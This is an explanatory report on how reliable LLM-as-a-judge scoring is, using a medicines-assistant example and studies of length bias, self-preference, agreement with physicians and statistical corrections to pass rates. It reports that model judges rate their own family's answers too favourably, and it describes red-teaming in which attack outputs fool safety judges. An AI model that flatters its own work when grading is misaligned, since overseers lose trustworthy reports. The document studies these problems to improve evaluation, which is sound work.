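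Statistical corrections for length work best on averages. One method fits a regression to the judge's preferences and estimates how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, this correction brought the rankings closer to those from human votes. Another method compares answers of matched length. Both can help a team choose between two versions of the assistant, but an operator can't use them to determine whether one long draft is safe. Penalising length in individual drafts could do harm, because adding a missing warning makes a draft longer.

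Changing the judging procedure has had mixed results. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of a judge model and a mitigation strategy on MT-Bench. Five seemed to improve accuracy, but only two of the gains (11.5 and 7.5 points) remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both came from the same strategy, used with different models, so a strategy that helps one model may not help another.

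### When the judge scores its own family's answers

Many organisations use the same model, or a close relative, to write answers and to score them. A preference for such answers is hard to measure because a strong model may deserve its own high marks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got round this by starting with criteria that a program can check, such as "use no commas", so that they knew the correct verdicts. For each judge, they calculated

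self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own failures / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failing outputs and 10% of other models' failing outputs, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio near 1.

On instruction-following criteria, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming tasks, where each criterion was a software test, the effect was clear for most judges. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, but its ratio was 20, so it was far more likely to make a mistake when it had written the code. The word "preference" may be misleading here, because a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code. If the medicines assistant misreads a leaflet,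 a judge built on the same model may repeat the misreading and pass the draft.

Pombal and colleagues then tested HealthBench, where no program can determine the right verdict, so they used the majority vote of five large judges. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than the panel did. Other judges, such as Llama 4 Maverick, were harder on their own answers than on other models'. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for negative criteria, which deduct points when met. This is a reason to write the kidney criterion as a requirement, "includes the warning", instead of deducting points for "omits the warning", although the study didn't test whether rewording removes the effect.

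Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every current model they tested. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, and each of the eight then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The measure compares the place that a model gives its own answer with the average place that the other seven give the same answer:

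bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other models place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's bias is +1. The bias was positive for all eight models and averaged +1.22 places. No physician ranked the answers, so we can't tell from the study which judge was right about any one of them. But the eight models can't all be right about their own answers, because the figures imply that they placed them at about 3.4 on average, and the correct ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

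Using a rubric and hiding the models' names made little difference to the bias. It appeared with and without a rubric. The main experiment hid the names, and revealing them reduced the bias by less than a tenth of a place. In conversations with simulated patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Older models varied more. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were biased towards their own outputs, that earlier Claude models had almost no such bias, and that Llama 3 8B was biased against its own outputs. It also tested for bias towards other models of the same family, which matters to a team that replaces its judge with a smaller model from the same company and expects independent scores.

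The most practical remedy for self-preference is a judge, or a panel of judges, from other model families. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as its members, but some of the bias remained. Removing criteria on which judges disagreed was also effective, though a team can't drop a safety requirement just because judges disagree about it. Whichever judge it picks, the team should estimate error rates on drafts that its own assistant wrote, because rates measured on another model's answers will not include any preference the judge has for the assistant's.

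### Outputs unlike those the team tested

Evidence that a score is valid can stop applying when the outputs change. The best-documented case is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful text, often with prompts designed to get past its safeguards. This produces far more text than people can read, so testers use a model judge to count the successes. Developers had validated such judges against human labels and reported high agreement.

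*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that this validation didn't transfer, for three reasons. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike the clearly harmful answers that judges learned to recognise. Models have different writing styles, so a judge validated on one may mis-score another's answers. And harm is harder to recognise in some topics, such as subtle propaganda, than in others, such as explicit violence.

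To measure the effect, the researchers used five attack methods to put harmful requests to four open models. An existing judge, StrongREJECT, screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. The labels ran from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its distribution of ratings supports the counts.)

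The researchers then gave four other safety judges 2,746 of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless. The judges' average accuracy was either 53% or 57%, as the paper gives both figures, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the text. When requests were sent unaltered, one judge was right on 45% of the outputs from a Llama model and 58% of those from a Gemma model.

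Changing the judges' thresholds did not solve the problem. The study tested this using the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For one judge on the Llama model's outputs, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attack methods, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between judges was not reliable evidence that they were right either, since on some requests they were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

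The "coin flip" description applies to a sample of outputs that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, so accuracy on all red-teaming outputs would be higher. But a red-teaming report counts flagged outputs as successes, so readers need to know how accurate judges are on these outputs to decide whether to believe the report.

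The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 harmless outputs. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. With a precision of 25%, a reported rate of 80% becomes 20%. Precision varied between models and attack methods, so testers need new human labels for each combination. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

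The paper also offers two new test sets. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right, and developers can use it to look for weaknesses in new judges. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 requests that judges handled most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. This makes the scores more trustworthy by narrowing what they cover, so it improves construct validity but reduces content validity. The medicines team would be doing the same if it dropped questions about kidney disease because the judge handles them badly.

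The medicines assistant faces milder versions of the same changes. A new underlying model may word its warnings more gently, a new leaflet may require a warning the judge has never had to recognise, and users may start writing in another language. After any of these changes, the 70% specificity the team measured on last year's drafts may no longer hold. Pharmacists would need to label a new sample of drafts to find out.

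## How well do automated scores match human review?

Pharmacists who label the same drafts won't agree on every one. One may accept "check with your doctor if you have a long-term condition" as a kidney warning, while another requires the word "kidney". If an automated judge agrees with one pharmacist on 82% of drafts, that could be a poor result or as good as another pharmacist would achieve. The team can't tell which until it knows how often pharmacists agree with each other.

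### Agreement between people as the yardstick

Suppose two reviewers each give the right pass-or-fail verdict with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time therefore agree on only 82% of drafts. An automated judge that is also right 90% of the time would agree with either reviewer on 82% of drafts, but with perfectly accurate labels on 90%. So a judge can seem to agree with humans more often than they agree with each other merely because researchers compared it with labels more accurate than one person's.

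Researchers can compare a judge with four kinds of standard, and agreement means something different for each.

| Standard | Example for the medicines assistant | What agreement shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd preference | Users vote for the better of two answers | The judge likes what users like | Users may not notice a missing warning |
| One expert | One pharmacist labels each draft | The judge decides as that pharmacist does | The labels include the pharmacist's slips and habits |
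| Panel with adjudication | Two pharmacists label each draft and a third settles disagreements | The judge matches a considered professional view | It is expensive, and the final labels hide the disagreements |
| Observed outcome | Users with kidney disease avoid Medicine A | The score predicts what happens to people | Outcomes are slow to appear and have many other causes |

Early confidence in model judges came largely from studies of which answers people preferred. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons below use ratings by experts or trained reviewers, so they don't show whether high-scoring answers lead to better outcomes.

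### HealthBench's grader and the physicians

HealthBench relies on GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, such as "pass",

F1 = 2 × (outputs that both the judge and the person passed) / (outputs the judge passed + outputs the person passed)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". The judge in the earlier example, which caught 70 of the 100 drafts that lacked a warning, gave the right verdict on 88% of all drafts, but its macro F1 is 0.73. Its F1 is 0.93 for passes and 0.54 for fails.

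OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's comparison. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical answers in Google's search results, repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the same responses and got 0.707.

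OpenAI's comparison of the grader with human review covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* used the grader on Google's answers, where 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. So OpenAI's comparison is weaker evidence for the grader's verdicts on those criteria.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested newer graders on full rubrics in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and two physicians independently judged whether an answer met each criterion. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. The two physicians' judgments had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other. All nine grader configurations scored higher against the settled labels, from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

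The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same settled labels, so the graders did not necessarily outperform them. But those two scores overstate the physicians' accuracy, because the adjudicators had to side with one of them in each disagreement. The formula above gives a fairer estimate. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, so each was right about 86% of the time if their mistakes were independent and equally common. By that estimate, the best grader is about as accurate as one physician.

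The graders did worse when they were compared with individual physicians' labels. On 52 of the original HealthBench cases, English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 when compared with each other. The change of standard probably explains part of the reversal, although the language and some of the cases also differed. The choice of physicians also matters. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a judge scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, on 82,500 decisions each.

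Agreement on single criteria can also hide a difference in overall harshness. All nine configurations tested by Hisada and colleagues gave lower overall scores than the physicians' labels implied. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average gap was 0.05 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.22 for GPT-6.1-Sol. If answers needed a score of 0.7 to be released, a gap of 0.22 would block many that the physicians' labels would let through.

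OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and physician-written answers scored 43.7, and notes that OpenAI built the benchmark. To interpret the 15-point gap, readers would need to know how closely the new benchmark's grader agrees with physicians, including on answers that physicians wrote.

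Experts from one country may also set the wrong standard for another. One translated criterion about chest pain required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers to Japanese users met it. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same answers did. Across the conversations that needed no changes, rewording the criteria for Japan reversed 17.7% of verdicts, while rescoring with unchanged criteria reversed 7.3%. The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, so a team choosing between models might not have noticed the problem.

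### Clinicians in Rwanda and instructors in a physics course

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Rwandan study in *npj Digital Medicine*, found a larger gap between LLM judges and experts. Six clinicians rated 524 responses to health queries on 11 criteria, and the study compared their ratings with those of five language models, used singly and in juries that combined several models' ratings. The best model matched the local clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. None matched them on demographic bias, meaning whether a response is wrong or unfair for a particular group of patients.

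The judges cost about 75 times less than the clinicians. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier paper by the same group, reports that six senior doctors rated 416 responses in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, also 524 in total, for about $9.17 per response. At that rate, the human ratings cost about $4,800, and the judges' ratings would cost about $64. But the judges' ratings were not equivalent to the clinicians' on seven of the 11 criteria.

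*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a physics exam. Four instructors and GPT-4o marked 20 handwritten answers to one problem. They marked ten answers on six skills, each worth up to three points, then marked the other ten with a more detailed checklist.

The study measured agreement between markers using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all markers give the same scores and near 0 when differences between markers are much larger than differences between answers. For total scores, the correlation in the first round was 0.88 among the instructors and 0.89 with GPT-4o included. In the second round, it was 0.94 among the instructors and 0.90 to 0.92 with GPT-4o included, depending on the temperature setting.

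These figures slightly overstate GPT-4o's performance. They measure the reliability of the markers' average score, so the four instructors can largely outweigh a poor fifth marker. Adding a marker should also raise the figure, because an average of five is steadier than an average of four. By the standard formula, a fifth instructor as consistent as the others would have raised 0.88 to about 0.90, and 0.94 to about 0.95. With GPT-4o as the fifth marker, the figure was slightly lower than this in the first round and further below it in the second. GPT-4o also marked generously, giving full marks to six of the first ten answers, while all four instructors gave full marks to only one.

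The results for individual skills in the first round are more informative:

| Skill | Four instructors | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises constant acceleration | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Chooses suitable equations of motion | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Converts between forms of a vector | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Extracts the relevant information | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| States which principles apply | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Carries out the mathematics | 0.41 | 0.51 |

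Agreement was high on the first three skills, where a marker can look for a particular equation or conversion. It was lower where markers had to decide how much credit an incomplete or unclear solution deserved. Adding a fifth marker tends to raise the statistic anyway, so the small increases in the last three rows don't show that GPT-4o improved the marking. Markers had the same difficulty with the totals for three middling answers, where agreement was only 0.28 among the instructors and 0.30 with GPT-4o included.

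The checklist probably helped. In the second round, the instructors' agreement on middling answers was 0.89, although the answers were different from those in the first round and very few were middling. With GPT-4o added, agreement was 0.77 to 0.90. But when the prompt included one example of a full-mark answer, agreement on middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one student an average of 18 out of 20. GPT-4o gave that student nearly full marks without the example and between 8.75 and 12.5 with it. A single perfect example may have led the model to penalise any departure from perfection.

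The results in Rwanda and the physics course most likely differ because of the kind of criteria used. Any qualified marker can tell from the page whether an equation is correct, but whether medical advice suits a group of patients in Rwanda depends on facts about those patients and their clinics that the response may not mention. The method of comparison also matters. The physics result is based on total scores, in which a mark too many for one skill can cancel a mark too few for another, while the Rwandan result counts each criterion separately.

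Judges also agree well with human reviewers on other tasks with explicit categories. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* found strong agreement between a judge and clinicians on summaries of patient records when the judge used a rubric that researchers had already validated with people.

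More precise criteria help human reviewers too. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* replaced ratings on a scale with a small set of specific yes-or-no questions. Agreement rose among experts, non-experts and in automated scoring, and reviewers took about half as long. Low agreement on a criterion may therefore be a reason to rewrite the criterion before replacing the automated judge or the reviewers.

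### Finding out why a judge and its reviewers disagree

An agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge is harsher than people, prefers long answers, or is simply erratic. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression that estimates these effects together. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the simplest case, a person and a judge both score answers from two models, A and B, from 1 to 10, and the regression assumes that each score reflects an underlying tendency

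*φ* = *β₀* + *β₁* × grader + *β₂* × model

"Grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between judge and person is therefore 2*β₁*, and between the two models it is 2*β₂*. The regression also estimates the cut-off points that turn *φ* into a score from 1 to 10. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when people have labelled only a few answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents this as a way to test the judge while answering the original question of which model is better.

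The medicines team could use a pass-or-fail version that includes the length of each draft:

log-odds of a pass = *β₀* + *β₁* × grader + *β₂* × version + *β₃* × length + *β₄* × grader × length

Suppose that pharmacists pass 80% of both short and long drafts, while the judge passes 80% of short ones and 92% of long ones. The length effect, *β₃*, averages over both kinds of grader, so it will be positive even though the pharmacists ignored length. The team needs to check *β₄*, which shows whether length affects the judge's verdicts more than the pharmacists'. Dubois and colleagues use a similar interaction to test whether a judge favours answers from its own model.

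With several reviewers, the regression can estimate each one's harshness, the average difference between human and judge scores, and how much disagreement comes from consistent differences in harshness. In one example, agreement between graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researchers adjusted for each grader's average harshness. The graders mostly agreed on which answers were better but differed in how high they scored them, which rescaling can correct.

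All of these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it performs on real judges. The method also can't establish whether the judge or the human reviewers are right when they disagree. If the judge passes more long drafts than the pharmacists do, the judge may be rewarding padding, or the pharmacists may be missing warnings near the end of long texts.

### Admitting a judge only if it matches local labels

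*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses automated judges only if they agree sufficiently with human reviewers. It was built at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, for teams that run applications such as staff assistants. A team's reviewers label some of its application's answers, and three candidate judges score the same answers. A judge can contribute to the automated score for a rubric only if its macro F1 against the reviewers' labels exceeds 0.5. A majority vote of the qualifying judges determines the score. If none qualifies, the tool gives no automated score and prompts the team to do more human review or change the rubric or judges.

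The principle is sound, but 0.5 is a low threshold. It excludes a judge that passes everything, because that judge's F1 for fails is zero. But in the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 drafts lack a warning, a judge that caught five of the 100 and wrongly failed five good drafts would score 0.52 and qualify. Tan and colleagues recommend that teams choose a threshold to suit their application. For a safety criterion, it makes more sense to set a minimum share of bad drafts that the judge must catch.

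The number of labels matters as much as the threshold. In a three-week pilot, each tester had to generate at least 30 test cases, and by default people reviewed 20% of the outputs. A set of 30 would therefore get six human labels, and those six might include no bad answers. Five of the six testers who completed a questionnaire said the tool made evaluation more efficient, but the pilot did not test whether the tool's scores were correct.

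In the project's experiments, automated judges matched human reviewers much better on some criteria than others, so each criterion needs its own check. Two people labelled 108 answers, and the researchers looked for the judge that best matched those labels on each criterion. When judges scored several criteria in one call, the best kappa was 0.82 for bias, 0.65 for clarity, 0.49 for empathy, 0.34 for verbosity and 0.17 for coherence. Using separate calls raised the best kappa to 0.56 for empathy and 0.38 for verbosity, partly because the researchers could also pick a different model for each. The researchers picked the best of several models and prompts using these same answers, so the results probably overstate how well the judges would do on new ones.

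Agreement in the Singapore tests was highest on bias, whereas in Rwanda no judge matched clinicians on demographic bias. One likely reason is that the Singapore researchers told one test chatbot to act like a prejudiced housing officer, and open prejudice is easy to recognise. Bias can be harder to recognise in polite medical advice that overlooks some patients' circumstances. A judge that detected bias in one team's application may therefore miss it in another's.

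### Where human review fails

Human labels also need checking. In the physics study, the instructors wrote the rubric together and practised on sample answers, yet their scores for one student were 7, 5, 6 and 1 out of 18. One instructor's published scores also include a 20, which is above the maximum. In HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found criteria that awarded seven points for stopping a medication and deducted ten for it, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria without reconciling them.

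A single careful reviewer can miss problems. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, a physician checked each criterion, and two others then reviewed the results without knowing whether a model or a person had written the text. Between them, the two flagged 6.4% of the criteria, mostly for structure, medical accuracy, clarity or weighting. Five criteria still contained foreign assumptions, each with a Japanese term that made the text look properly adapted.

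Reviewers also become less consistent when they are tired, according to research cited by Tan and colleagues, who warn that people who have to review every small change to an application may skip the labelling and rely on the judge alone. Their tool is meant to save effort by showing reviewers a judge's suggested label and highlighting the relevant claims. This may help a tired reviewer find the right sentence, but it may also lead the reviewer to accept the judge's mistake. The tool requires reviewers to choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve", but the researchers don't report testing whether this stops reviewers from deferring to the judge.

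Deference to the judge is particularly harmful when the labels are used to test it. Suppose 100 drafts lack the kidney warning and the judge passes 30 of them. If pharmacists see those verdicts and accept 15 of the 30 mistakes, they will label only 85 drafts as bad. The judge caught 70, so its specificity will appear to be 82% (70 of 85) instead of 70%. Pharmacists should therefore label the calibration set before they see any automated verdict.

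### Dividing the work

A judge suits a large volume of narrow decisions for which the evidence is in the text and experts largely agree. People should handle criteria that depend on local knowledge, answers that are partly right, and decisions about what the criteria should be. For the medicines assistant, the work might divide like this:

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check the dose field and the link | Rule-based check | The correct result is exact |
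| Look for a clearly worded kidney warning | Model judge, with blind labels from pharmacists on a sample | The evidence is in the draft, and a yes-or-no criterion can describe it |
| Decide whether a vague or partial warning is enough | Pharmacist | Judges and people are both least consistent on middling answers |
| Decide whether advice suits a particular group of patients | Pharmacist or clinician who knows those patients | The draft may not contain the relevant facts |
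| Compare the clarity of two versions | Model judge on many drafts, people on some of them | Single verdicts are unreliable, but averages can still be useful |
| Decide which warnings are mandatory | Several pharmacists, with a way to settle disagreements | Their decision is the standard for every later score |

Automation saves enough money to pay for this human work. In Hisada and colleagues' test, the commercial graders cost between 0.08 and 0.6 cents per verdict, so grading a draft on five criteria would cost at most about three cents. That excludes the cost of writing the rubric and labelling the calibration set, which a small project may never recover. At the Rwandan cost ratio of 75 to one, a team that can afford 200 pharmacist reviews a week could keep 150 and spend the money from the other 50 on 3,750 automated reviews.

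The pharmacists should use some of their 150 reviews on a random sample of the drafts that the judge passed, not just on those that it failed or that were hard for it to score. Otherwise, a draft that passed despite a missing warning would reach the user without anyone having read it.

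## What does a pass rate show, and can it settle a release?

The medicines team's judge passes 92% of a new version's drafts. The judge wrongly passes some drafts and wrongly fails others, so the share that pharmacists would accept could be higher or lower. A team that has measured the judge's error rates can use them to estimate the true share. Whether that estimate is precise enough to justify a release depends mainly on how many drafts people have labelled.

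### Working back from the pass rate

Let *θ* be the share of drafts that are acceptable. The judge's passes consist of acceptable drafts that it rightly passes (sensitivity) and unacceptable ones that it fails to catch (1 − specificity):

pass rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives

pass rate = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

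and so

*θ* = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. If the medicines judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the estimate is 0.62 / 0.65, so about 95.4% of the drafts are acceptable. For 10,000 drafts, the formula implies these counts:

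| | Acceptable (9,538) | Unacceptable (462) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes (9,200)** | 9,061 | 139 |
| **Judge fails (800)** | 477 | 323 |

About 1.5% of the passed drafts and about 40% of the failed drafts are bad, so about 60% of the failed drafts are acceptable.

The raw pass rate understates quality here, as it does with this judge whenever more than 86% of drafts are acceptable. Below that point it overstates quality. If only 60% were acceptable, for example, the judge would still pass 69%. Raw pass rates also make versions look more alike than they are, because with this judge a true difference of ten points shows up as only 6.5 points.

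### A specificity that rests on 30 drafts

Suppose the team estimated the specificity of 0.70 from 30 bad drafts, of which the judge caught 21. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 0.52 to 0.83. With the pass rate and sensitivity held fixed, the results are:

| Specificity | Acceptable drafts overall | Bad drafts among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 93.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.70 | 95.4% | 1.5% |
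| 0.83 | 96.2% | 0.7% |

The overall estimate changes by less than three points, but the share of bad drafts reaching users changes almost fivefold. These 30 drafts are too few to show that fewer than 2% of released answers omit a required warning. The team would need about 240 bad drafts, with the judge still catching 70% of them, to bring the upper end of the range down to 2%.

Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the estimate even more. Suppose the team measured sensitivity on 200 acceptable drafts and the judge passed 190, which gives an interval of about 0.91 to 0.97. With a sensitivity of 0.97, the formula implies that 2.4% of passed drafts are bad, but with 0.91 it implies that 101.6% of all drafts are acceptable, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly fails 9% of good drafts should fail about 9% of drafts even if all of them are acceptable, but this judge failed only 8%.

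Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one interval. If the judge scores *n* drafts, and the calibration set contains *m₀* unacceptable and *m₁* acceptable drafts, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*m₀* + *θ*² *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*m₁*] / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)²

where *p* is the pass rate, *q₀* the specificity and *q₁* the sensitivity. The three terms in the numerator cover the drafts that the judge scored, the measurement of specificity, and the measurement of sensitivity. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. The published method also makes small adjustments, such as adding one imaginary success and one failure to each calibration count, so that it works better with few labels.

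For 10,000 scored drafts and the 230 labels above, the interval runs from 91% to 100%. More than nine-tenths of the numerator comes from the sensitivity term, so scoring another million drafts would barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of label is most needed. By their rule, about 190 of the 230 labels should go to acceptable drafts. That split suits an estimate of overall quality, but a team more concerned with bad drafts that slip through would want a somewhat larger share of labels on bad drafts.

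The method's intervals are reliable but often wide. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time for all six models, but on average they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

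With very few labels, the correction can be useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one film collection, the specificity estimate used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Adding the average disagreement

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels in a simpler way. People label a random sample of the drafts that the judge has scored, and the team calculates how far the judge's verdicts differ from theirs on average:

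estimate = pass rate − average of (judge's verdict − person's verdict)

If the judge passes 184 of 200 sampled drafts and the pharmacists accept 191, the judge's pass rate on the sample is 3.5 points lower than the pharmacists'. The team adds 3.5 points to the judge's overall pass rate of 92% and gets 95.5%. It doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity. A tuned version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

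Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. Their formulas give the following margins for the medicines example, if pharmacists label 230 randomly chosen drafts and the judge scores 10,000:

| Method | 95% margin around 95.4% |
|---|---|
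| Pharmacists' labels alone | ±2.7 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±2.4 points |

The margins are approximate, since a random sample of 230 would contain only about 11 bad drafts. Even so, two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, their correction beats human labels alone only if between 17% and 83% of the outputs are acceptable. When 95% are acceptable, the judge would need about 96% on both measures. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

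A judge can therefore be useful for sorting drafts and still add little to an estimate of overall quality. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a way to check this in advance for the tuned method. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, *m* the number of labelled outputs and *N* the total, then

effective number of labels = *m* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

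In the medicines example, *ρ*² is about 0.25, so the 230 labels combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 305 labels alone. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The guidance also recommends labelling at least 30 randomly chosen outputs from each version. It recommends a separate set of labels for adjusting the judge's prompt, because a judge adjusted on the same labels will look more accurate on those outputs than it is on the rest.

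Scores from a judge that agrees closely with people still need correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 falsely found a difference in about 37% of tests, compared with the accepted rate of 5%. A small, consistent bias towards one version can cause this, because it looks statistically significant when there are many scores.

### Testing a version against a limit

A release rule usually sets a limit, such as "no more than 5% of drafts may be unacceptable". With an estimated 4.6% of its drafts unacceptable, the new version of the medicines assistant seems to meet it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It works as follows:

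1. The team calculates how many drafts the judge would fail if the version were exactly at the limit. Here that is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.25%.
2. It subtracts a safety margin, which grows as the number of labels shrinks. The team sets the margin so that it will wrongly approve a version at the limit only about 5% of the time.
3. It approves the version only if the judge fails a smaller share of drafts than the resulting threshold.

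With 30 bad and 200 acceptable drafts in the calibration set, the threshold falls from 8.25% to 5.7%. The judge failed 8% of this version's drafts, so the team can't approve it. Any version would find it hard to pass, because the judge would fail about 5% of even a flawless version's drafts. The true rate of bad drafts would need to be about 1% for the team to have an even chance of showing that it is below 5%.

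Feng and colleagues compared this test with others on synthetic data and on collections of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. The test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good, but tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. The researchers accept some loss of power because their test shows which of the judge's error rates is causing the difficulty. The medicines judge's difficulty comes from failing 5% of acceptable drafts, so labelling more acceptable drafts would help most.

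### When two versions share a calibration set

Labelling a new calibration set for each version is expensive, so a team may want to reuse the old one. Prediction-powered inference generally doesn't allow this. If only 80% of a new version's drafts were acceptable and the judge passed 82%, adding the old version's correction of 3.4 points would give an estimate of 85.4%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity would give the right answer, 80%. Lee and colleagues present this kind of reuse as the method's main advantage, but it depends on the judge having the same error rates for both versions.

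A small change in the judge's error rates can reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose 95% of the old version's drafts are acceptable and 97% of the new version's are. The new version words its warnings more gently, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge passes 91.8% of the old drafts and 88.2% of the new ones. Correcting both with the old calibration set gives 95.0% and 89.5%. The better version now looks 5.5 points worse, up from 3.6 points before the correction.

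Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, and other models judged the answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's advantage:

| Method | Estimate (true value +4.8 points) | 95% interval |
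|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
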